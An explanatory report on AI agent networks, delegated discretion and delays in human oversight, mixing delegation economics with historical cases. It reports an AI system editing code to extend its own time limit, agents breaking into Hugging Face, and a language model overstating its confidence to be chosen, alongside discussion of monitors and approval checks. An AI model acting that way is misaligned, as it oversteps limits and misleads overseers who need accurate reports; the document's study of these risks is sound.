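# Delegated discretion and delayed oversight in networks of AI agents

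## What is delegated discretion, and why does oversight of AI agents lag?

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal by repeatedly planning, acting through software tools or machines, and observing the result. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model that powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent may search a company's files, edit code, send an email or pay an invoice, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits. Companies have begun to run agents in groups that divide up a job.

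An agent's principal is the person, organisation or other agent on whose behalf it acts. Principals rarely watch every step. They set a goal, the agents work towards it, and someone finds out what happened minutes or even weeks later. How much damage a mistake does in the meantime depends a good deal on how much freedom the agents had and how long a correction takes to arrive.

### Agents and the networks they form

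*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes an agent from an ordinary use of a language model by its repeating cycle. The model plans how to make progress, then surrounding software, the "harness", turns the plan into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model, which plans again. Reid and colleagues use "plan" for output that would count as planning if a person produced it, and they claim nothing about human-like thought. The cycle lets an agent try another route when its first one fails. It also means that nobody can work out an agent's behaviour from its instructions alone, because each action depends on the result of the one before.

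Agents form a network when one agent's behaviour can depend on another's. The link may be a message, a call from one program to another, or a folder that both agents read and write. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes how, in a system of five specialised agents called Magentic-One, a web-browsing agent can pass the files it downloads to a coding agent, which then works on material it did not select. Magentic-One also has a coordinator, an agent that assigns work to the others and combines their results. Subdelegation occurs when an agent passes on part of its task together with some of its authority, and the principal at the top may never have heard of the agent that ends up acting.

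A network's topology is the pattern of which agents can send information or instructions to which others. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems of roughly this kind, where a router agent passes a query to a specialist and often only one agent is active at a time. In a star, a coordinator hands out tasks and collects the answers, as when a coding agent starts several workers in parallel. In a ring, each agent passes work to its neighbour and the last passes it back to the first, so an agent can receive work derived from its own output. In an all-to-all network, every agent can reach every other, and a shared message board has much the same effect. With fifty agents, a chain or a star needs 49 links, a ring needs 50 and an all-to-all network needs 1,225. A message between two agents can take up to 49 steps in the chain or a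 one-way ring, at most two in the star and one in the all-to-all network.

Real networks mix these shapes, and many companies have not yet built a network on purpose. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare outside coding, though separate agents might interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

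### Delegating the judgment as well as the action

People have long delegated actions to machines. A script that deletes every file older than ninety days, for example, does only that. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that users of AI agents also delegate the judgment about which procedure to follow. This is delegated discretion. A user who tells an agent to free up space on a server hasn't told it to delete any particular file. The agent has to decide what counts as clutter, whether to compress or delete it, and whether to ask first.

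Discretion has a drawback that Passi and Singh call the goal-plan-execution gap, the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did. Some of the gap arises when the model turns a goal into a plan, because it can misread the user's intention or fill in a missing detail wrongly. More of it arises when the agent carries out the plan and revises it because a tool fails or a file contains something unexpected.

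One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Users could set a time limit on an experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to make the experiment faster. Extending the limit would help the experiment finish but defeat the limit's purpose.

Passi and Singh's other example comes from a computational biology laboratory they observed. The laboratory gave an agent data on the movements of fruit flies while a small light went on and off, and asked it to compare the flies' speed with the light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average the speed of each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent all of them. By luck, that fly moved at close to the group's mean speed, so the answer fell within the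 permitted tolerance and the test marked it correct. The team discovered what the agent had done only when they went back over its steps, and the lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

For anyone running a network, the fly is arguably more worrying than the time limit. People are likely to check a result that looks wrong, but one that looks right goes straight to the next agent even if the method was bad, and the fly chosen next time may not be typical.

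### How much freedom agents have now

One figure for the trend is a rise in tools that act, as opposed to tools that only read or analyse, from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, monitored public repositories of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading open standard for connecting agents to tools, and sorted 177,436 tools by what they let an agent do. The 65% is a share of downloads. Among the tools on offer, only 36% are action tools, so developers download them out of proportion to their number. For tools from registered companies the rise was steeper, from 21% to 71%. Much of it came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. (In a chart caption in UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same work, the starting share is 24%. Stein's paper has 27%.)

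The rise is large on either figure, but downloads are limited evidence of what agents do. A download shows that a tool was installed, not that an agent ever used it. Stein had download counts for 3,854 of 19,388 tool packages, and 90% of the downloads were for software and IT work. MCP dates from November 2024, so the 27% describes its first month. Stein also separates an agent's action space, meaning what its tools allow, from its autonomy, meaning how far it goes without direction, which depends on how the operator configures it. An agent that has a payment tool but must ask before every payment has a wide action space and little discretion. The download figures therefore show that agents can act on more of the world, but not whether people let them choose what to do there.

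The best records of how people delegate to AI agents and supervise them concern coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, though they shortened somewhat afterwards. The median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds throughout. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with users approving fewer actions beforehand and stepping in more when something looks wrong.

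Anthropic has since changed the default, and from August 2026 an automated classifier checks each action in place of the user in new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as reasons that users were approving 97% of the prompts they saw and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. It also cites a test in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and people at work may well do better than testers who were not guarding their own code. But the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty prompts, and such fatigue probably affects other users too.

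Surveys of companies are harder to reconcile. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. In Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), more than half of the 3,600 managers reported having AI that acts within set rules without routine review or finishes whole processes without approval. Their answers cover chatbots and older process automation as well as agents, though. PYMNTS, a business publisher, found that 89% of large American companies use agents but only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently.

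Firms may even be growing more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share of firms that let agents change live systems with only automated checks, or plan to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a large change in one month may be partly due to differences in who answered. Coding agents clearly have more freedom than they did a year ago. Outside coding, large companies use agents widely but seem undecided about how much freedom to give them.

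Agent activity is growing. By August 2026, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many calls to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that looks after the protocol.

### Why corrections arrive late

Oversight lag is the time from an agent's wrong action until a correction takes effect. It has four parts: noticing the error, understanding and reporting it, deciding what to do, and putting the decision into effect. These parts have different causes, so a fix that shortens one may not shorten the others.

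People are slow to notice agents' mistakes partly because there is so much to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Its five agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log. Reliability makes the problem worse because people stop looking closely at an agent that is nearly always right. Automated monitors work faster, but many review actions only afterward. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion. An agent that goes wrong in the first minute of a 45-minute run could continue unnoticed for well over an hour. A check before each action, like Anthropic's classifier, removes this delay for the problems it catches, but the user no longer double-checks the commands it lets through (11%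 in Anthropic's test).

After an alert, somebody still has to work out what happened and whether other agents are involved, then warn a person with the authority to act, a step known as escalation. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and stresses that each team may see only part of what happened. A researcher with a transcript sees odd model behaviour, security staff see suspicious use of credentials, and an infrastructure operator sees a faulty service. Each view suggests a different response. Adding agents produces more records without showing how the agents' actions connect, and Reid and colleagues expect escalation procedures designed for a human pace to be overwhelmed.

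Someone must then decide whether to halt the agents. Halting them throws away useful work, the evidence is usually incomplete, and the person who received the warning may not be sure that the choice is theirs. In a survey described by Help Net Security, 37% of respondents said that AI had confused who owns a decision. Passi and Singh want organisations to settle in advance who can halt an agent or revoke its credentials. The agents keep acting while people wait for better evidence, even though waiting can feel cautious.

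Even a firm decision to stop an agent takes time to carry out. Only 65% of organisations in EY's survey said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. The order also has to reach every running copy of the agent and every other agent that received part of the task. Withdrawing a permission is hard when nobody knows it exists, and 25% of the companies in Help Net Security's account that had deployed AI quickly reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions.

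### A worked example with fifty agents

Suppose that fifty agents each take 12 actions an hour. The network then takes 600 actions an hour, or ten a minute. One agent makes a mistake. Noticing it takes 10 minutes, understanding it and passing it on takes 60, deciding takes 20, and stopping the agents takes 5. The figures are invented for easy arithmetic, but the structure is general. With *N* agents, *r* actions per agent per hour and a lag of *L* hours, the number of further actions before the network halts is

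*N* × *r* × *L* = 50 × 12 × (95 ÷ 60) = 950.

The mistaken agent takes only 19 of these 950 actions, and some of those may be harmless. Most of the agents may be doing sound work unrelated to the mistake, and a halt would stop that work too. But if other agents rely on the mistaken agent's output, the number of harmful actions rises, in the worst case to nearly all 950.

In this example, getting the warning to the right person faster saves more time than detecting the problem faster. A perfect detector, which cuts noticing from 10 minutes to zero, would mean 100 fewer actions during the lag. Getting the warning to the right person in 15 minutes instead of 60 would mean 450 fewer. Doubling the number of agents would double the total to 1,900 actions even if the lag stayed at 95 minutes, and the lag would probably grow because the same reviewers would have twice as much to read. Twelve actions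 an hour per agent is also slow. If each agent acted once every 45 seconds, the length of a median turn in Claude Code, the network would take more than 6,300 actions in the same 95 minutes.

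## When should the agent on the spot decide?

Slow supervision is a reason to worry about what agents do in the meantime, but also a reason to let them decide. With a lag like the 95 minutes in the example of the fifty agents, every order is based on outdated information. The agent on the spot can see the current situation, but it may misread it or favor something its principal doesn't want. Economists have studied this tradeoff between control and knowledge for more than forty years, mostly in relationships between managers and their subordinates.

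### How old can the centre's information get?

The standard model goes back to Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1980). An agent knows something the principal doesn't and prefers a somewhat different action than the principal would. The principal can't pay the agent to behave differently but can decide which actions to allow. In the usual version, the loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and the right one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

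To add delay, suppose that an agent manages a company's servers, and that the right number of servers to keep running follows a random walk, moving up or down in unpredictable steps that don't depend on earlier ones. The change over an hour has variance *s*, and the centre's information is *T* hours old. Because the steps are as likely to go up as down, the centre can do no better than order the number that was right *T* hours ago. The variances of independent steps add up, so the centre's average squared error is *sT*.

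The local agent sees current demand, but it has a bias *b*, a constant lean in one direction, and it misreads demand by a random amount with variance *v*. Its average squared error is *b*² + *v*. The principal should delegate when this is the smaller loss:

*b*² + *v* < *sT*, which means *T* > (*b*² + *v*) ÷ *s*.

If *s* is 4, the right number of servers typically drifts by about two in an hour. If the agent keeps three servers too many on average (*b* = 3) and misreads demand by about one (*v* = 1), the break-even delay is (9 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.5 hours. When the centre's information is 95 minutes old, the centre loses about 6.3 and the agent would lose 10, so the centre should keep control even though its orders are stale.

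Bias matters more here than accuracy. Halving the agent's bias cuts the break-even delay from 2.5 hours to about 49 minutes, whereas a perfect reading of demand would cut it only to 2 hours 15 minutes. The rule also assumes that demand follows a random walk, so old information gets worse without limit. Many quantities instead return to a known average, which the centre can always use as its estimate. If demand varied around its average with a variance of 8, the centre would never lose more than 8, so no delay would justify handing the decision to an agent that loses 10.

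### Capping the agent's freedom

A principal can also let the agent choose within limits. Suppose that the right action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the agent sees it exactly but always prefers an action *b* higher. If the principal gives a fixed order, the best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the agent can choose any action, it overshoots by *b* every time, and the loss is *b*², or 0.040 when *b* is 0.2.

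Now let the principal set a cap *c*. As long as the right action is below *c* − *b*, the agent takes what it wants and the loss is *b*². When the right action is higher, the agent stops at the cap, and the loss is the squared distance between the cap and the right action. Averaging over all cases gives an expected loss of

*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³] ÷ 3.

Raising the cap slightly changes the expected loss at a rate of *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. For *b* = 0.2, the best cap is therefore 0.8, which lowers the expected loss to *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or about 0.029. This is roughly a quarter less than the loss with full discretion and about a third of the loss from a fixed order.

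The cap works because the agent hits it only when the right action is above 0.6. The right action averages 0.8 in those cases, so the agent does what a well-chosen order would have made it do. In the other 60% of cases, the benefit of the agent's knowledge outweighs the harm from its bias. The best cap falls as the bias grows. At *b* = 0.5 it reaches 0.5, and the agent always stops at the cap, so its freedom has no benefit.

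This calculation requires knowing how likely each situation is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who doesn't know this and judges a rule by its worst case. It proves that when *b* is at most 0.5, no fixed set of permitted actions has a worst-case loss below *b*². The cap of 0.8 has a worst-case loss of exactly 0.04, the same as letting the agent choose freely, so imposing it leaves this principal no better or worse off.

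A lottery over permissions can do better. In an example from He and colleagues with *b* = 0.5, the principal orders 0.25 with probability one third and otherwise lets the agent choose anything between 0.5 and 1. This reduces the worst-case expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.19, and their best rule reduces it to about 0.17. The best rule has a default action that is always available, a gap just above the default, and a higher range whose limits vary at random. The gap stops the agent from drifting slightly upwards when there is no need, because the agent has to make a large move or none. For an agent with a bias of 0.2, though, even the best lottery reduces the worst-case loss by only about 2%, which hardly seems enough to justify having to explain to an auditor why permissions depend on chance.

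### Keeping the final say

Many principals would rather ask the agent for advice and decide for themselves. But an agent that wants more than the principal does will overstate the case for more, and a sensible principal will discount its report. In the capped example with *b* = 0.2, the agent can credibly report only whether the right action is above or below 0.1, and the principal then orders 0.55 or 0.05. (When the right action is exactly 0.1, the agent would like 0.3, which is equally far from both orders, so it has no reason to lie.) The average loss is about 0.061, which is worse than the 0.040 from letting the agent decide freely.

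*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal should generally delegate to a better-informed agent instead of consulting it, unless their conflict is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Approval prompts are a kind of veto, so this result counts against them. However, the harm arises because an agent that expects a veto has reason to adjust its proposals so that they pass, and it is unclear how far today's AI agents do that. If they don't, a veto may be less harmful than in Dessein's model.

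A veto may also give its holder little actual control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent each investigate possible projects. The principal learns which is best with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed one accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse, so the agent's choice prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

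Suppose a supervisor of five agents understands half of their proposals well enough to judge them, and the agents are informed 90% of the time. The agents then have real authority over 45% of decisions. If the supervisor takes on fifty agents and can judge only 5% of proposals, the agents' share rises to about 86%, although the rules haven't changed. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code prompts is consistent with this, though it could also mean only that the agent was usually right. But the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so they were evidently not judging each one.

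*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the argument to AI systems that advise managers. A system that draws up the list of options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers sign off on every decision, because they never see the options it left out.

Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority is that it encourages initiative. An agent gains less from investigating if the principal may overrule it. Suppose that the principal is informed half the time and that her favourite project gives the agent 60% of the benefit of its own. By investigating successfully, the agent gains 50% of the full benefit under her authority and 70% under delegation. This incentive probably matters less for software, since an operator can set how long an agent searches. Overload and urgency, which Aghion and Tirole also list as sources of real authority for subordinates,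 probably matter more.

They also describe "contingent delegation", in which the agent starts without approval and the principal may stop the project later at a cost. People now supervise coding agents in a similar way. If reversal costs 40, the principal steps in when a better project would have earned 100 more but not when it would have earned 10 more, so small mistakes stand. The arrangement depends on the cost of reversal staying moderate. In a network, that cost is likely to grow with the delay, as other agents build on the work.

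### When actions have to fit together

The decisions discussed so far don't depend on one another. In 1972 the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out team theory, which deals with people who share a goal but have different information and can't easily tell each other everything. A small example shows how the need to coordinate decisions changes the case for delegation.

Two agents each choose an action. The centre has the same forecast for both, and the right action at each site differs from that forecast by an independent random amount. The team loses the squared error at each site plus *k* times the squared gap between the two actions. Losses are scaled so that the average is 1 when the centre orders both agents to follow the forecast. If each agent instead moves a fraction *g* of the way from the forecast to the right action at its site, the average loss is (1 − *g*)² + *kg*².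 This is lowest when *g* = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*), where the loss is *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 4, agents that adapt fully to local conditions lose 4, four times as much as the out-of-date centre. Agents that adapt only a fifth of the way lose 0.8, and a centre that knew both local conditions when it decided would lose about 0.44. When fitting together matters this much, the centre therefore does better than agents that each pursue the local best. But agents that know how much the fit matters still do better than a centre with stale information, though with *k* = 9 their advantage is only 10%.

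Real divisions don't fully share a goal. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models two division managers who each know their own local conditions and care more about their own division's profit. Either the managers talk to each other and then decide separately, or they both report to a headquarters that decides for them. In the model, letting the managers decide can work better even when the divisions have to match closely. As matching becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local conditions and imposes a compromise, so the managers exaggerate more in their reports. When they talk directly, the need to match gives each a reason to listen, so they exaggerate less.

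The table applies Alonso and colleagues' profit formulas to four cases. The losses are per unit of variance in local conditions.

| Importance of matching (*δ*) | Manager's weight on own division (*λ*) | Loss if headquarters decides | Loss if divisions decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.421 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.539 | 0.567 |

A weight of 50% means a manager cares equally about both divisions. Separate decisions do better at any weight up to 17/28 (about 61%), however important matching is, and at any weight if matching matters little. Headquarters does better only when the managers are strongly partial and matching is important. But in the 60% case the advantage of separate decisions is less than half of one per cent, while in the row below it the advantage of headquarters is about 8%. An organisation that is unsure how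 partial its divisions are might reasonably lean towards letting headquarters decide when their work has to match.

The result also requires the divisions to communicate before they act. Alonso and colleagues mention General Motors, where Alfred Sloan set up a committee in 1923 so that engineers from different divisions could exchange information while each division kept its authority. The model has one round of messages and no delay. The divisions would lose part of their advantage if messages between them were slow or unreliable, but their advantage would grow if only communication with headquarters were slow.

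### How well the models fit AI agents

Recent work on AI agents has mostly extended the theory, with a few experiments. One difficulty is that the principal may not know the agent's bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) criticise Aghion and Tirole's and Dessein's models on this ground in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. The break-even rule can account for some of this uncertainty. If the principal's best guess for *b* is 3, with a standard deviation of 2, the average value of *b*² is 9 + 4 = 13, and the break-even delay rises from 2.5 hours to 3.5.

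Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should be willing to hand an agent every possible decision only if their values are nearly identical and the principal trusts the agent's beliefs. Much less agreement can be enough for a particular kind of decision. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Bob knows one value the box doesn't contain, but he either overvalues every outcome by 4 or undervalues every outcome by 3. Alice earns 2 on average if she always opens the box and about 1.92 if Bob decides, so his extra knowledge nearly makes up for his distorted values.

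They also add reach, meaning the problems that an agent has access to. In another example, Bob has the same values and beliefs as Alice, but he can open two good boxes that she can't. The average payoff per box rises from about 0.67 to 1.9. Reach can also give an agent access to worse options. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal might learn by trial whether to delegate, but note that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

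People may misjudge which agent suits them. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants could delegate to an AI agent that had learned from their choices or to one that followed their written instructions. Most (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who picked the instructed agent believed, on average, that it matched their preferences better, when the agent that had learned from their choices actually did. For about three-quarters of participants, choices conveyed their preferences at least as well as instructions did.

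Bias may also differ between users. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models the loss from delegating to generative AI with one term for the system's bias relative to the average person and another for its failure to adapt to the individual. The second term grows with the square of the user's distance from the average, so people with unusual preferences have less reason to delegate. The same presumably applies to companies with unusual procedures.

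An agent's bias may also change from one situation to the next. The AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit only when experiments ran over, which a constant *b* cannot describe. The worst-case rule from He and colleagues remains optimal if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias, even if the bias varies with the situation in an unknown way. However, the principal must then treat the agent as if its bias were always at the limit.

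Copies of one model may share a bias, which is one source of correlated error. If fifty copies of the server agent each keep three servers too many, the company runs 150 too many. If the fifty biases were up or down at random, the total would typically be off by about 22. However, one correction may fix a shared bias everywhere. If the operator could remove it by telling every copy to aim three lower, the break-even delay would drop to 15 minutes. A self-interested human agent would anticipate such a correction and pad the figure, but software may not.

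An operator who relies on agents' own reports to estimate their reliability risks being misled by agents that overstate their confidence. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an agent that reports its confidence before a task and earns a fee if the user delegates the task to it. The user sees the outcome only after delegating, and the agent has a reputation for both honesty and ability. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this model. If users took every report as honest, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could bluff without harming its reputation.

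Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that such reporting would destroy 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss (71%) comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who understood the bluffing couldn't recover it. The experiment rewarded the model for being chosen, and a company's own agents may have no such incentive, although the paper argues that training on human approval can have a similar effect. Estimating *b* and *v* from checked results would be safer than estimating them from an agent's stated confidence.

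The squared loss may be the least realistic assumption, because it treats errors as differing only in size, while deleting a database differs in kind from tidying it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also considers whether anyone can undo a task's result and how easily someone can check it. It recommends stricter controls on irreversible actions, and more trust or more expensive oversight where results are hard to verify. The paper doesn't test the framework, but its advice fits Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, which is useless when a decision can't be reversed. For example, an agent might draft emails without asking but need approval to send them.

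## How have field organisations and spacecraft worked with slow communication?

Forest rangers, ships' captains and spacecraft have often had to act without waiting for approval because the answer would have arrived too late. Their records show how delegation works in practice. Most of these records come from organisations that lasted, so they are better evidence of how an arrangement worked than of why it succeeded.

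### Forest rangers

In the 1950s, several hundred rangers each ran a district of national forest for the United States Forest Service. They arranged timber sales, issued grazing permits and fought fires, often a long way from any senior official. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied five rangers in different parts of the country for his book *The Forest Ranger* (1960), to find out why the Service stayed unified. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a podcast episode about the book, lists the pressures that could have divided it: difficult communication, local firms that wanted the forests' resources, and the rangers' own preferences.

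Kaufman's answer is partly that headquarters had already made many of the decisions, which he called "preformed". Officials anticipated the situations that rangers would meet, sorted them into categories and laid down the steps for each. A ranger then only had to work out which category applied. Rangers don't need to contact headquarters under this method, so delay doesn't matter. But the method fails in situations that nobody anticipated, and a ranger who picks the wrong category will carry out the wrong steps.

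Rangers also kept official diaries of their workdays and sent in regular reports, and inspectors visited to compare the paperwork with the forest. A false diary entry could go unnoticed only if it matched the reports, the accounts and the trees. These checks were slow, and an inspector who found a bad timber sale couldn't undo the felling. The checks probably worked mostly as a deterrent, because a ranger who expected an inspection next year had a reason to follow the manual now.

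The Service also transferred rangers often. Rangers who expected to move had less reason to side with their neighbours against headquarters, and their successors might find whatever they had hidden. The Service selected and trained rangers to have both the will and the skill to carry out its policies, since a willing but unskilled ranger could do as much harm as a skilled one who opposed them. In the delegation model's terms, the Service reduced the agent's bias before it delegated any decisions.

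We can't tell from Kaufman's evidence which of these devices mattered most, because he studied five rangers in one agency that used them all at once. Uniformity also had drawbacks. Kaufman had warned in *The Forest Ranger* of "the hazards of managerial success", as he later reminded a critic in *Let's Look Again*. An agency with so much compliance and consensus might struggle to adapt when its surroundings changed, and he came to think the worry was justified. Other critics argued that the Service's system of transfers and promotions had kept out people sympathetic to newer constituencies such as environmental groups. *Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger Thirty Years Later* (Tipple and Wellman, 1991) describes a shift from simplicity and homogeneity to complexity and diversity, and decisions fixed in advance work better in simple conditions.

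### The East India Company's captains

The English East India Company, founded in 1600, faced a much longer delay. A ship took around six months to sail between England and India, so getting an answer to a question could easily take more than a year. British History Online's *East Indies*, a collection of summaries of official records, includes a dispute from October 1633. George Willoughby, one of the Company's men in India, had seized and displaced another, Henry Sill, at the trading post of Armagon. His accusers told the directors in London that he had acted without authority and out of malice. Willoughby replied that he had stopped excessive private trade and that the private traders were attacking him to bring it back. The directors had to judge between these accounts long after Sill had lost his post.

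Private trade meant trading on one's own account while working for the Company, often with goods carried in its ships. The directors had good reason to call this an abuse, because a captain who traded for himself took up cargo space and might make detours or compete with his employer. British History Online records that in February 1634 the Company fined Nicholas Brethers, a ship's surgeon, £20 for private trade and other misdemeanours, but let him have his goods.

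Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the effects of captains' private trade. They used ships' logs, journals, letters from trading posts, ledgers and reports to reconstruct 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833, and mapped the links between ports season by season. Captains seeking private profit linked ports that the Company's official trade would have left separate, creating a dense trading network that nobody had planned. In Scientific American's *Rogue Captains Built First Global Market*, Erikson says that the Company ended up with more goods in its network and could respond better to changing markets in the East.

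The two views are compatible, because a captain could cheat his employer on one voyage and still leave it with a useful new route. Columbia Magazine quotes the authors describing private trade as illegitimate and formally censured, and Erikson adds that the Company sometimes punished it. In the simple delegation model the agent's bias always harms the principal, but here it also sent captains to new ports. In its early years, the Dutch East India Company was far larger than the English one. Erikson's later book, *Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (2014), attributes the English Company's competitive advantage to its combination of decentralised administration and allowances for private trade.

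Voyage records show where ships went, but they are weaker evidence of what would have happened under stricter control. The Company might have found some of the same ports by paying captains to explore. Erikson and Bearman also argue that the opportunity was temporary, because the network the captains built eventually undermined their own position. The Company's gains did not necessarily benefit the people it traded with or came to rule.

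By the second half of the century the directors were licensing at least some private trade. *A Calendar of The Court Minutes* records that they gave three men permission to ship their own goods in early 1668. *A Calendar of The Court Minutes etc., of The East India Company*, covering 1671–73, records a Committee for Private Trade setting one man's share of the cargo space. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, explains that such permission helped the Company discipline people it rarely saw. The right to trade made a post in Asia worth far more than its salary, and an employee lost that right if the Company dismissed him.

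Delay weakens this threat, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an employee earns £100 a year from private trade and could gain £200 by cheating the Company, and that dismissal always follows but takes 18 months to reach him. If he hoped to stay for ten years, cheating would cost him 8.5 years of trade, or £850, so he would stay honest. If he planned to go home in three years, it would cost him only £150, so he would profit by cheating. Slow punishment can therefore still deter an employee who expects to stay in the job long enough.

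### Signal delay and safe mode

Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. At the greatest distance, a command sent in response to a fault arrives about 45 minutes after the fault occurs, even if an engineer on Earth replies at once. Every two years or so, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and controllers stop sending commands for about two weeks.

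Spacecraft deal with slow communication partly through safe mode, a default state that a craft enters when something fails. The onboard software stops planned activities, switches off nonessential equipment, turns the solar panels towards the Sun, and waits for instructions. It can do this without diagnosing the fault. A craft with power and a working radio can usually wait while engineers find the cause.

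Waiting still causes problems. NASA's Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, entered safe mode on 6 May 1999, and its team needed about a week to recover it. That delayed an experiment with autonomous software and helped cut the time allotted to it from three weeks to one. In some situations, waiting would ruin the mission. If a craft stops its engine during the braking burn that puts it into orbit, it will fly past the planet, so mission teams may program it to continue through faults that would normally trigger safe mode.

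### Remote Agent

Remote Agent, the experiment that lost two of its three weeks, was a program that took goals from the ground and worked out how to achieve them. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes its main parts: a planner that turned goals into a schedule, an executive that carried out the schedule, and a diagnostic component called Livingstone that inferred the state of the craft from its sensors. When something failed, the executive first tried a simple remedy, such as switching a camera off and on again, and then requested a new plan. If the problem was too serious, the software stopped trying to fix it and waited for help from Earth, according to *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, an announcement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

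Fast, simplified simulators helped the engineers find more than 800 bugs in Remote Agent in six months, whereas one of the most realistic test systems could run only ten tests in four weeks. As the flight approached, the engineers became reluctant to fix bugs, because each fix changed a program they had already tested and might not have time to test again. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. The engineers also made it possible to disable Remote Agent completely with a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection.

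The program took control on 17 May. Radio signals took 14 minutes to make the round trip when the craft was 126 million kilometres away, according to SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space*. The link carried only about 1,000 bits a second, so sending the program's compressed 4.7-megabyte file would take more than ten hours. The craft couldn't communicate at all while it pointed its camera at asteroids.

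Engineers soon simulated a stuck camera switch, and Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera on. But at about seven the next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent hadn't turned off the ion engine on schedule. The craft was in no apparent danger, so they used low-level commands to gather information before ending the run. By late afternoon they had found the cause. Two parts of the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. This could happen only if the two parts ran in an unlucky order, which had never occurred on the ground despite thousands of chances.

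A system can succeed thousands of times in testing and still have a fault that appears often in use. If a fault occurs once in 3,000 actions on average, a tester who tries 3,000 actions has about a 37% chance of missing it. The fifty agents in the earlier example, which together take 600 actions an hour, would encounter it about every five hours.

The team wrote a patch, but the project's managers decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough. They let Remote Agent run again on the Friday with the bug still in place, but with a new six-hour set of tasks and a contingency plan in case of another deadlock. During this run, some supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence, but its record of the spacecraft's state was now wrong. The error did no harm, and the experiment met all of its objectives.

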